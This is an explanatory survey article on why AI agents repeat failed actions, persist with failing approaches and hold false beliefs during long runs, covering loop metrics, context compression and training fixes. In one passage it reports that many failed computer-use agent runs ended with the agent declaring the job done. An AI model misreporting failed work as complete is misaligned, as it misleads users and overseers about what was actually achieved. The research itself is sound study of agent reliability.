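# Repeated mistakes and failure to learn from feedback in long AI agent runs

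## Kinds of repeated mistake and three possible causes

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again, often for dozens or hundreds of steps. Agents edit software, search the web, operate computer programs and play games. Some of their failures come from a single bad step. In others, the agent continues with something after seeing evidence that it does not work. It may send the same command after the same error, try many variations of a plan that cannot succeed, or keep asserting something that its own results contradict. Researchers have recorded this behaviour since 2022 and have explained it in different ways. The cause may be the model's limited ability to learn during a task, its poor tracking of its own progress, or the software around it.

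### How an agent run works

Most agents still follow a design from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At each step the environment returns an observation, such as an error message, the text of a web page or a screenshot. The model reads it along with the record of earlier steps and picks the next action. In the paper's notation, the action aₜ depends on the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. ReAct also lets the model write "thoughts". A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context, so later steps can use it. The full record of thoughts, actions and observations in a run is called the trajectory. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, calls this loop of thought, action and observation still the dominant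 scaffold.

A scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that supplies the prompts and tools, manages memory and decides when the run stops. *PaperBench* (2025), a test in which agents try to replicate AI research, uses a simple scaffold that lets the agent call tools until it runs out of steps or time. When the text approaches the limit of the context window (the amount a model can read at once), this scaffold deletes old messages and keeps the instructions. Other scaffolds replace the old messages with a summary. Both methods are forms of compression.

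The model's weights, the numerical values produced by training, don't change during a run. After an agent hits an error at step 12, the same model runs at step 13 with a slightly longer text to read. Anything it learns during the task must come from that text, which is called in-context learning. Some scaffolds try to put the lesson into words. In *Reflexion* (2023), one model acts, a second scores the result, and a third writes feedback into a memory that the next attempt reads. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, reports that Reflexion scored 91% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 67% for the baseline. Text in the context can therefore change what a model does, at least when a separate evaluator has determined that the attempt failed.

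### Loops, failing approaches and false beliefs

Suppose an agent runs a command to install a program, gets the reply "package not found", and runs the same command four more times with the same reply. This is an exact loop. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a looping action as a step whose tool call, arguments and observation are all identical to those of an earlier step. A computer can apply this definition without judgement. The earlier step doesn't have to be the previous one, so an agent that alternates between two useless calls also qualifies.

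Other studies define a loop differently, which makes loop rates hard to compare across studies. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) requires the same call with the same arguments for at least three turns in a row, and found this in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), in which a model tries to open a mechanical puzzle by moving its joints, counts any sequence of three or more actions that appears at least twice in a trial.

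Repeating a failing approach is harder to detect than repeating an action. For example, an agent connecting a web application to its database might see the error "connection refused" and change the password, then the user name, then the timeout, and then rewrite the connection code, even though the actual problem is that the database server is not running. No action repeats and each edit looks reasonable by itself, but they all assume that the application's settings or code are wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which classifies 6,967 agent mistakes, uses the category "flawed strategy" for an overall approach that cannot achieve the goal. Such a strategy becomes a repeated mistake when the agent persists with it. *Improving Methodologies* looks for this persistence by comparing the wording of consecutive reasoning steps, and flags a run as stagnant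 when their similarity exceeds 75%. This test would miss an agent that describes the same plan in different words.

The remaining kind, the false belief, may involve no repetition. For example, an agent lists the contents of a folder, and the listing does not include the customer file it wants. The agent then writes that the file is in the folder and bases its next three steps on that claim. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, explains that an agent cannot observe the true state of its environment directly, so it works from a "belief state", its own understanding of its surroundings, which it has to keep updating. A wrong guess made before the agent has looked is ordinary uncertainty, and it counts as a false belief here only if the agent states it or acts on it after seeing evidence against it.

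One kind of repeated mistake can cause or prolong another. If the agent wrongly believed that the package existed under a certain name, that belief would keep the installation loop going. A false belief can also lead to what *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) calls "silent semantic drift", where every action looks plausible but the agent has already stopped doing what the user wanted.

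Much repetition is sensible. A programmer reruns the tests after each edit, and a script asks a server every minute whether a job has finished. Chen and colleagues allow for much of this, since their rule doesn't count a repeated call as a loop if it returns a new observation. But the rule can still count useful repetition as a loop. If a server answers "still running" twice, the call and the observation are the same both times, but the agent learns from the second answer that the job still hasn't finished. Similarly, if tests fail identically after an edit, the unchanged output shows that the edit did not help.

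Some studies therefore rely on judgement. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses "step loop" only for steps that an agent repeats without justification. *BenchTrace* (2026) uses a narrower category, "feedback blindness", for repeating an action after negative feedback on that same action. *LAMB* (2026) calls an action redundant if, given past observations and the rules of the environment, it neither advances a pending subgoal nor resolves an uncertainty that matters to the task. It sorts the redundant actions in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, into five types. Reducing one type of repetition evidently doesn't always reduce another. One agent, PABU, had cut down on needlessly re-examining things it had already seen, but failed retries still made up 20% of all its actions.

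### What repetition costs

Trying again is a good policy when the tries differ. If an agent makes ten independent tries, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so it succeeds at least once 97% of the time. But if every try repeats the same idea, a wrong idea fails all ten times, and the chance of success stays at 30%.

Real agents fall between these two extremes. Suppose that after each failure the agent keeps its old idea with probability 80% and draws a new one with probability 20%. Each further try then succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the probability that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.94⁹, or about 60%. Long tasks magnify the difference between agents because they contain many such obstacles. With five obstacles in a row and ten tries at each, the agent with independent tries finishes 87% of the time, the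 one that usually keeps its old idea finishes 8% of the time, and the one that never changes its idea finishes about once in 400 runs.

An agent that learns from feedback can do better than one that makes independent attempts. Suppose three of ten candidate fixes work. Each random pick from the ten has a 30% chance of success, but an agent that rules out each fix that fails must succeed by the eighth try, because only seven can fail.

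Field data roughly fit this account. In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026), getting stuck midway accounted for roughly 42% to 49% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Gemma, a smaller Google model, though that category includes poor planning as well as going back and forth. *Step-level Optimization* reports far more repeated actions in failed runs than in successful ones, though harder tasks may explain part of the difference. It also reports that a sizeable share of the failed runs ended with the agent declaring the job done. Longer runs seem to make the problem worse. In one study that Albayaydh and colleagues review, software agents increasingly reread files and repeated failed tool calls as their conversations grew.

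### Early reports

Agents have repeated their mistakes since the ReAct design was introduced. Yao and colleagues labelled 200 trajectories by hand on HotpotQA, a question-answering test for which their agent searched Wikipedia. Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% when the same model reasoned without acting. These errors include runs in which the agent got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. The paper describes this pattern as frequent but gives no separate count. It also contains an early example of a false belief. An agent working without written thoughts kept taking actions that assumed a pepper shaker was in a sink, although its context showed that it was not there.

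*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu et al., 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, from a Linux terminal to a card game, and recorded how each run ended. Apart from completion, the most common ending was running out of turns, which happened in an average of 24.9% of runs for commercial models and 36.9% for open ones. The rate varied widely by environment, from zero in the card game to 82.5% in the lateral-thinking puzzles.

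In the conference version of *AgentBench*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) identified repetition as the main reason runs hit the limit. These runs lasted 25.5 rounds on average, against 7.95 for completed runs. In more than 90% of the runs that hit the limit, at least two responses within a ten-round stretch were near-copies, scoring 0.8 or more on Rouge-L, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers used a ten-round stretch because an agent may cycle through several states, such as entering a room, opening a drawer, closing it and leaving. They also cut each trajectory at the point where the scaffold began to drop old messages, so the repetition occurred while the agent still had the whole record. Lost history therefore cannot be the only cause. Rouge-L is a loose test, though, because an orderly search through numbered cabinets can also score high if the agent phrases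 every step alike.

For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the same scaffold, each attempted a household task in a game: putting a clean bar of soap on a countertop. GPT-3.5 opened cabinet 1, found a cloth, closed the cabinet and tried to examine cabinet 2 without first going there. The game replied that cabinet 1 was closed. The agent apologised, opened cabinet 1 again, found the same cloth and kept repeating these steps. GPT-4 searched all four cabinets, both basins and the toilet, then said there was no soap in the room. When the game replied that nothing happened, GPT-4 kept searching and found the soap on the countertop.

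### Three explanations and what each predicts

Agents seem to learn unreliably within a task, so evidence in the context does not always improve their next choice. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues for a version of the most pessimistic view, that agents do not learn within a task at all. It holds that an agent reading a growing log lacks a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps everything the history implies about the present situation, and that more reasoning over the raw text cannot make up for this. A flat claim that agents cannot learn this way is too strong, because in one AgentBench run Claude 2 got a database error, saw that a column name with spaces needed quotation marks, then got a second error about the table name and fixed that too.

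Another possible cause is weak self-monitoring. The agent could use the evidence if it considered it, but it does not notice that its work has stalled. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) treats monitoring as a component separate from memory and reasoning. This component compares actual outcomes with predicted ones and triggers a new plan when needed.

The scaffold may also be at fault. It may delete the record of a failure, and Chen and colleagues found that loops become far more common when it shortens the history. It may also pass on observations that give the model little new information. *Probing an Embodied LLM* points out that a failed attempt to move a joint leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the model sees the same state again and has no new signal to change course. Noisier observations were associated with fewer loops. Sampling settings are another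 possible cause. Yao and colleagues suspected greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token and so tends to repeat an action when the context has barely changed. *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents* partly supports this. Adapting the randomness of the sampling cut one model's loop rate from 26.7% to 22.9% and another's from 13.7% to 8.2%, but most of the loops remained.

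The explanations differ in what they lead one to expect when an experimenter changes one thing about the run.

| Change | No learning within the task | Weak self-monitoring | Scaffold design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the full history | Repeats continue, because the record does not improve the next choice | Repeats continue until something prompts a review | Repeats become rare, if missing history caused them |
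| Tell the agent that it is stuck | Little lasting change | Marked improvement, since the agent already has the evidence | Little change, unless the message supplies something the scaffold had left out |
| Change the scaffold, keep the model | Little change | Improvement where the new scaffold adds a check on progress | Large change |
| Change the model, keep the scaffold | Fewer repeats in models that learn better from context | Fewer repeats in models that track their progress better | Similar rates across models |

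GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same scaffold in the soap runs, which suggests that the scaffold isn't the only cause of the repeated mistakes, but this evidence comes from a single task.

Results do not always point to a single cause. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small models on a choice among four candidate actions. The probability of issuing a particular call was 0.06 before the model had tried it and 0.54 after the model had seen it fail. The record of the failure made the model more likely to repeat the call, and the paper attributes this to language models' tendency to copy text already in their context. It proposes changing the scaffold to pass on the diagnosis and leave out the wording of the failed call. Because a scaffold can make up for a weakness in the model, fixing a problem by changing the scaffold does not prove that the scaffold caused it.

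Improvement across models also has more than one possible explanation. Albayaydh and colleagues note that METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks agents can complete, credits the growth in that length mainly to greater reliability and better error recovery. Models could be recovering better because they learn more from each failure or because they notice sooner that something is wrong. Distinguishing these explanations would require telling both older and newer models that they are stuck and seeing whether the gap between them closes.

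## Exact repeats when an agent's history is shortened

The scaffold is the easiest of the three suspected causes to test, because an experimenter can shorten an agent's history without changing the model, tools or tasks. In DeLoop, the source of the exact-loop rule described earlier, Chen and colleagues from Google and three American universities ran this test on Qwen, Llama and Gemini models. They also deleted single entries from the history, blocked repeated calls and retrained some of the models on loops those models had produced.

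### How DeLoop counts repeats

A looping action, or repeat, is a step whose call and observation both match those of an earlier step. DeLoop ignores spacing and argument order when comparing calls, but observations must match character for character. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one repeat, so a run with one harmless repeat counts as much as a run with twenty. When the main model's history was compressed, though, its looping runs contained 6.5 repeats on average.

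Most of the experiments use CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. In one task, the agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds the next unvisited server and another marks a server as visited. The agent searches from row 3, column 0, and the tool returns the server at 3,0. After some useful work elsewhere, the agent repeats the search twice and gets 3,0 both times, because it hasn't marked that server as visited. These two repeats are looping actions. The agent does mark the server later in the run, so the model was evidently able to produce the right call, but produced it several steps late.

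### Loop rates with and without compression

The agent had at most 30 turns per task. When its history passed a set length, the scaffold kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and had the same model summarise everything in between. The scaffold prompted the model to preserve exact values and the actions it had already taken.

Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history. With summaries at 8,192 tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word), it looped in 51.0% of runs. The rate was 57.3% at 4,096 tokens and 64.7% at 2,048. When old messages were cut off at 4,096 tokens without a summary, the model looped in 65.3% of runs.

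Compression increased exact repeats from 6.6% to 24.8% of the agent's actions, while near-duplicates, such as a call to the same tool with slightly different arguments, fell from 46.7% to 34.3%. Lost records would produce this pattern. A summary can leave the agent in much the same position as before an action, with no record of having taken it. Because the agent used greedy decoding, it is then likely to choose the same action again.

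Other models responded less uniformly. For the Gemini models, the table covers only tasks long enough to trigger compression, which began at 1,400 tokens for those models.

| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, summarised history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 47.1% |
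| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% |

DeLoop's main text reports a larger increase for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a factor of 2.9. That figure compares long runs with compressed history to all of the model's full-history runs, including short ones in which it had little chance to loop. The factor is 1.9 when both kinds of run are compared on the same tasks. Llama-3.1-8B looped as often with its full history as without it, so missing history does not explain its looping.

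### Do loops cause failure?

Runs that loop fail more often. With compression, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others, while Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others. The loops may not have caused these failures. Hard tasks could lead to both, because they take more steps and later steps are more likely to be repeats. For Qwen3-8B, the share of looping actions rose from 4.1% in the first five steps to 42.8% in steps 15 to 19. An agent that has misunderstood its task is also likely to repeat actions and give a wrong answer.

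Chen and colleagues later trained most of the loops away, which allows a rough check of whether looping caused the failures. If looping accounted for the whole 17-point gap in Qwen3-8B's failure rates, cutting its loop rate by 51 points should have raised its success rate by about 9 points (0.51 × 17). It rose by 0.8 points. For Qwen3-14B, with a gap of 23 points and a cut of 31, the expected gain was 7 points and the actual gain was 7.2. So loops may have caused failures in the larger model and been mostly a symptom of other problems in the smaller one. But the training also changed how soon the agents answered, so neither comparison isolates the effect of loops. In another test, sampling Qwen3-8B's outputs more randomly raised its loop rate to 63.3% and its success rate from 25.1% to 29.3%.

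### What the agent does with a record of its actions

To test whether missing records cause repeats, Chen and colleagues picked 300 points in compressed runs, just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action. They made two versions of the history at each point, one with the latest completed call and its result and one without, and sampled the next action eight times from each. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing.

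The record of an earlier call therefore has a large effect on the next action, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents learn nothing within a task. The agent also distinguished pointless repeats from sensible ones. The record cut repetition from 53.3% to 16.5% at points where the agent had looped, but only from 64.8% to 51.7% at points where the same call had earlier returned something different, so that another try was reasonable. When the record is missing, repeating the call isn't necessarily a mistake by the model, because nothing in its context indicates that it has already made the call.

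Missing records cause only some of the repeats. Under compression, 25.2% of Qwen3-8B's runs repeated a call whose full text was still in the context. Another 32.1% repeated only calls that the scaffold had replaced with a summary. The 25.2% is close to the model's 29.0% loop rate with the full history, so removing records roughly doubled looping by adding to a tendency the model already had.

The 3.3% in the deletion test is compatible with the 29.0% for whole runs because a small risk at each step adds up. With a 3.3% chance of a repeat at each of 12 steps, about the length of a full-history run, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.967¹², or 33%. This comparison is rough because the deletion test covers just the latest call. The effect of a record also fades. In a separate test, the agent repeated a call 4.9% of the time immediately after making it, and 16.5% of the time at the later point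 where it had looped.

Missing records do not seem to be the whole problem, because agents still looped often when their summaries listed past actions. Qwen3-8B looped in 57.3% of runs with the ordinary summary, compared with 52.0% with a trace of executed calls, 54.0% with warnings about earlier actions and 62.7% with a ledger of actions already tried. On Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a structured trace had the highest looping rate of five methods, at 64.4%. Qwen3-8B did better, at 42.7%, when the scaffold retrieved relevant old entries from a memory, but that is still well above the full-history rate.

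Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent often fails to use a record it has. But in their own tests, a single line stating that the agent had made the call, and what it returned, prevented repeats almost as well as the original record. At 150 points where the agent had looped, it repeated the call 15.3% of the time with the original record, 17.6% with the single line and 43.3% with neither. The ledgers may have omitted or garbled some of the calls, or one entry in a long list may have less effect than a line on its own, but the loop rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

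### Blocking, reflection and training

The simplest remedy is to forbid repeats. The researchers added a blocker that refused to run any call the agent had already made and returned the earlier result with a warning. Few repeated calls then ran, but the agent still proposed them in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. The number of steps per task fell only slightly, from 15.00 to 14.71, and the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.3%.

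Another test used a reflection prompt based on Reflexion. When a stuck detector, like those in some coding tools, found the agent repeating itself, the agent had to criticise its own work before acting again. It still looped in 55.3% of runs, compared with 58.7% with only a plain reminder that it was stuck.

These results are evidence against weak self-monitoring as the main cause of Qwen3-8B's repeats, because warnings should have helped if it were. The model kept attempting repeats even though the blocker gave a warning with every refusal, nearly five times per task on average. A stronger model might respond differently to the same warnings.

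The remedy that worked was training. When a run contains a looping action and the agent later breaks out of the loop, that run provides a pair of examples. The history before the looping action is the prompt x, the looping action is the rejected response y⁻, and the first later action that is neither a repeat nor the same call is the preferred response y⁺. In the server example, the repeated search is y⁻ and marking the server is y⁺. The method, direct preference optimisation, then adjusts the model to minimise

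L = −log σ(β[r⁺ − r⁻]), where r = log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x).

Here π is the model in training and π₀ the original, so r⁺ and r⁻ measure how much more probable training has made the preferred action and the rejected, looping action. The function σ turns the gap between them into a number between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.05, controls how strongly the gap counts. The loss falls as training makes the preferred action more probable relative to the looping one. Nobody has to label the pairs or find out whether the run succeeded. Of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from runs that failed.

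| Model | Full history: loops / success | Summarised: loops / success | Summarised, after training: loops / success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% / 31.7% | 57.3% / 25.1% | 6.1% / 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% / 54.0% | 42.9% / 45.1% | 12.3% / 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% / 46.7% | 38.5% / 37.7% | 12.9% / 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% / 17.5% | 43.7% / 17.8% | 2.0% / 19.4% |

After training, the two larger Qwen models recovered most of the success they had lost to compression. Qwen3-8B solved hardly any more tasks than before, but its steps per task fell from 15.00 to 4.67. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained version answered within four steps on average. Both versions succeeded in 30.1% of runs on those tasks, but the trained version took 2.7 steps and the original took 13.0.

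The looping actions in the pairs were essential. Qwen3-8B still looped in 37.7% of runs when the researchers trained it only to imitate the preferred actions. In a separate test, training on pairs of random actions from the agent's own runs left the loop rate at 69.5%, while the same amount of training on about 1,000 loop pairs brought it to 9.4%.

The model mainly learned to avoid the repeat. At 250 points where the original had looped, the model repeated the call in 6.0% of cases, down from 15.6%. It didn't make the recorded recovery more often (20.8% before, 19.2% after), but it submitted a final answer far more often (24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%). Ending runs sooner reduces loops by itself, because the agent has fewer chances to repeat anything. Chen and colleagues express this as a bound. If every action after compression has at least a probability δ of being a repeat, an agent that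 makes at most ε repeats per task can take at most ε/δ actions after compression on average. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, that is 2.5 actions. An agent can exceed this limit only by getting better at telling new actions from old ones.

The trained model did improve in that respect. Among runs that reached steps 5 to 9, looping actions in that range fell from 22.3% of steps to 4.1%. Repeated calls that returned something new fell much less, from 10.6% of all steps to 5.8%.

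The benefit outside CodeGym varied. A version of Qwen3-8B that also trained on loops from other environments cut its loop rate on a web research test from 22.4% to 1.2% with no loss of accuracy. But an agent that can't do the task anyway gains little from no longer repeating itself. In AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps, the same model's loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but its success rate slipped from 7.0% to 5.8%.

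### Repeated compression in AppWorld

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also used AppWorld, with a stronger model, MiniMax-M3. Agents in AppWorld can look up almost anything again, so they can usually recover a fact dropped from the history in a step or two, but compression still led to more errors. The researchers took 590 moments at which the scaffold had summarised the history, restored the apps to their state at that moment, and let the agent continue for up to five actions from either the summary or the uncompressed recent history. The first action from a summary produced 0.108 more errors on average than the first action from the uncompressed history, or about one extra error for every nine summaries. Repeated calls rose by only 0.031 at the first action and by more at the second. The researchers suggest that the agent first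 acts on a poor understanding of its progress, hits an error, and then redoes earlier work to recover.

Forgotten facts can't be the whole explanation here either. At three of the four history limits tested, dropping the oldest messages worked as well as summarising them or slightly better, although it discards more information. Summarising was clearly better only at the tightest limit, by 72.8% to 42.2%. According to Min and colleagues, the summaries lost the agent's sense of its current position. At the last step of a task, with a 2,048-token limit, the agent correctly stopped or tried to stop in 44.6% of samples when it worked from a summary, 66.6% with its full history and 77.2% with only the latest messages.

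As a remedy, they rewrote the instructions for the summary and did not change the agent. They generated several summaries at each of 12 points, ranked them by how many errors and repeats followed, and had a model revise the instructions based on the rankings. MiniMax-M3's success rate rose from 71.4% to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% without compression. The new instructions raised the success rate of a second model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% it reached with its full history.

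This result looks much more favorable to the scaffold explanation than DeLoop's failed ledgers. Both models are far more capable than Qwen3-8B and may write and use summaries better. But the revised instructions also contain advice about AppWorld, such as which app holds the user's contacts and which call ends a task. This advice could help even an agent that had forgotten nothing, and may be why Kimi did better with summaries than with its full history.

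A follow-up, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measured the harm from each compression separately. For each of 197 compressions, the researchers ran the rest of the task nine times with the summary and nine times without it. The summary lengthened the rest of the run in 151 cases, but by more than five steps in only 12. Even in runs that failed, 43 of 67 compressions made no difference to success. But in 11 of the 197 cases, the summary lost something the agent badly needed and cut the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

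### Larger models and longer contexts

DeLoop's main experiments use small models and compress the history at 4,096 tokens, or at 1,400 for Gemini, while some current models can read a million. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested three frontier models on long tasks such as PaperBench. For the two with million-token windows, starting compression earlier or later had no measurable effect on scores. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, did worse on PaperBench when compression began earlier.

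Compression is common in practice. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites data from 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions. Sessions that needed compression accounted for 44.2% of all tokens, and the median compression removed 72.8% of the context. Compression can also make capable models less accurate. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 200 tasks that agents had solved three times out of three. After compression, average accuracy on these tasks was 56.7%, and the best model reached 68.5%. Some of that drop would have occurred anyway, because agents had solved a few of the tasks three times by luck.

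How the history is shortened also matters. Satish and colleagues compared several methods on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, though they did not count loops. Qwen3.5-35B solved 53.0% of issues with its full history and 42.0% when summaries replaced all of it. It solved 53.7% when the scaffold blanked out old tool results but kept the agent's actions. This fits DeLoop's finding that the record of having acted is what matters. But the effect depends on the model and on how often the scaffold clears results. Clearing them after every step cut another model, Devstral, from 55.7% to 38.7%.

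Shortening the history still increases repeats in some of the newest models. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on answering questions from files, databases and the web. The scaffold rewrote the agent's memory after every step, and any identical action counted as a repeat, whatever it returned. Compression raised the share of runs with a repeat by 16 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by 12 for GPT-6 Astra. The study sorted the models into three groups, and in each group compression changed accuracy by at most two points on average.

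The models repeated actions for two different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash mostly did so to recover information lost when their history was shortened. Only 14% of their repeats re-checked something still in memory, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. When asked which of four exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms, GPT-5.5 normally answered in five to seven calls. With compression, it recorded the same answer by the ninth call, then used about 300 more actions to check it. A better record would help Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, but GPT-5.5 already had the answer in its memory.

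Giving GPT-5.5 a description of the data that the rewrites couldn't alter largely prevented these very long runs. Compression raised the share of GPT-5.5 runs that reached 100 calls by 10.7 points without the description and by 1.6 points with it.

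## Loops in puzzles and household games across seventeen models

TIDE, a February 2026 framework for measuring how agents improve during a task, covers 17 models on five tasks, whereas Chen and colleagues compared seven models, mostly on one set of tool-calling tasks. Three of the TIDE tasks are puzzles in which the agent can see the whole state at every step: BlocksWorld (stacking blocks into a given arrangement), FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into a hole) and Sudoku. In the other two, some information is hidden. In ALFWorld, the household game, the agent learns what is in a cupboard only by going to it or opening it. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it has to search for a product that fits a request. TIDE tracks progress over short runs of 15 steps in WebShop, 20 or 30 in the puzzles and 60 in ALFWorld.

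### How TIDE counts loops

In TIDE, a cycle is a series of actions that returns the agent to an earlier state. The first time through a cycle doesn't count as looping, but if the agent immediately repeats exactly the same cycle, every action in the repeat counts. The loop ratio is the number of these repeated actions divided by the total number of actions.

Suppose an agent in FrozenLake takes three useful steps and then walks into a wall five times. Each bump leaves it where it was, so each bump is a cycle of one action. Only the four bumps after the first count, so the loop ratio is 4/8, or 50%. If the agent had bumped the wall once, walked away, come back and bumped it again, the ratio would be zero. Chen and colleagues would count that second bump, because their rule covers any repeated call that returns the same observation.

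TIDE calculates the loop ratio from the combined actions of all of a model's runs on a task, so long runs carry more weight. If four runs finish in six steps each, and a fifth takes two useful steps and then makes the same failed move 28 times, the loop ratio is 27/54, or 50%, although only one run in five got stuck. The pseudocode in TIDE's appendix, read literally, also misses cycles of more than one action, such as repeatedly stepping left and then right, because it overwrites its record of a cycle before the agent can complete a repeat. If the reported ratios came from code that works this way, they count only consecutive repeats of a single action.

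### Differences between models

On FrozenLake, Mistral-7B spent 63.3% of its actions in loops and Qwen3-4B-Instruct spent 32.0%. The rates for DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and the two Gemini 2.5 models were near zero. The models received the same tasks in the same format, so the scaffold alone can't explain a gap this large.

The gap doesn't show that the stronger models learn more from failure, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 97% of the FrozenLake puzzles, and a model that rarely makes a wrong move has few to repeat. It would be fairer to compare only what each model does after a failed move.

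Strong reasoning did not always prevent loops. The open model gpt-oss-120b had a loop ratio above 9% on two of the five tasks. It solved every BlocksWorld puzzle but only 50.7% of the ALFWorld tasks, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 80.7% of the ALFWorld tasks. TIDE concludes that thinking longer before each move does not by itself make an agent better at adapting to the results.

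They also applied the measure to existing recordings of agents that operate computers through screenshots, treating two nearly identical screenshots as the same state. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a loop ratio of 1.4% in OSWorld, a test on desktop computers, and 21.6% in WindowsAgentArena, a similar test on Windows. A model's loop ratio can therefore depend heavily on its environment. For most of the agents in OSWorld, about half of the looping actions were clicks. The researchers suspect that these agents often misjudged where a button was, so the screen didn't change and they clicked again. If so, some of these loops may come from inaccurate clicking rather than bad planning.

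### Removing the history

TIDE also tests how much agents gain from the record of their earlier steps. The researchers ran each model once with its history and once with only the current state. They scored the runs by the area under the success curve, which is the share of tasks solved by each step, averaged over all the steps allowed. Early solutions count for more than late ones, and no model can reach 100 because every task takes several steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.2 on BlocksWorld even though it solved every puzzle.

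| Model | BlocksWorld: with / without history | FrozenLake: with / without history | ALFWorld: with / without history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.2 / 32.7 | 34.7 / 36.1 | 46.7 / 0.0 |
| GLM-4-32B | 57.5 / 27.0 | 49.9 / 44.4 | 29.0 / 0.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 51.3 / 63.0 | 48.8 / 70.7 | 9.8 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.2 / 74.9 | 75.0 / 73.3 | 62.9 / 0.7 |

In ALFWorld, agents without a history achieved almost nothing, because they forgot what they had found. In the puzzles, removing the history sometimes helped, most of all for Phi-4-reasoning. Across the three puzzles and 17 models, it raised the score in 11 of 51 cases, seven of them in FrozenLake, and in all but four of the 11 the gain was under three points. These figures support a weaker claim than TIDE's conclusion that unmanaged memory is often harmful in tasks like these.

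A history can help an imperfect player even when the whole puzzle is in view, because the board looks the same after a failed move as before it, and only the history shows that the agent has already tried that move. Llama-3.3-70B's score in BlocksWorld more than doubled with the history, which suggests that agents learn something within a task. Some of that gain may have come from the model seeing its own earlier plans, since the history included its reasoning as well as its actions.

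The benefit levelled off after about five steps, so recent steps seem to matter most. When four small models worked from summaries of their runs instead, their scores fell in 19 of 20 comparisons.

### Overconfidence

To look for a cause, TIDE compared the entropy of the agents' actions inside and outside loops. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible actions, so it is low when the model strongly favors one. Entropy was much lower on looping steps, and TIDE concludes that most loops stem from overconfidence.

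The finding doesn't establish whether the confidence or the loop came first. Loops would consist mostly of confident steps whatever started them, because an uncertain agent soon picks a different move. An agent that picks a certain move with probability 0.5 will repeat it four more times in 6% of cases (0.5⁴), while one that picks it with probability 0.95 will do so in 81%. The loop may also produce the confidence. In the *Feedback That Backfires* experiment described earlier, a failed call became more probable once it was in the model's context. Either way, an agent that is almost certain of its next move will rarely escape by chance, so something in the context has to make that move less probable.

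### Games with hidden rules

BlocksWorld and Sudoku prompts explain the rules. In less familiar environments, an agent has to work out the rules from the results of its actions, and it can fail at this without ever looping. *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces four environments of this kind. In one, Turn On Lights, the agent has 200 steps to switch on every light, but each light responds only under a hidden condition, for example that light 2 is on and light 1 is off. If the condition isn't met, the agent gets a generic failure message.

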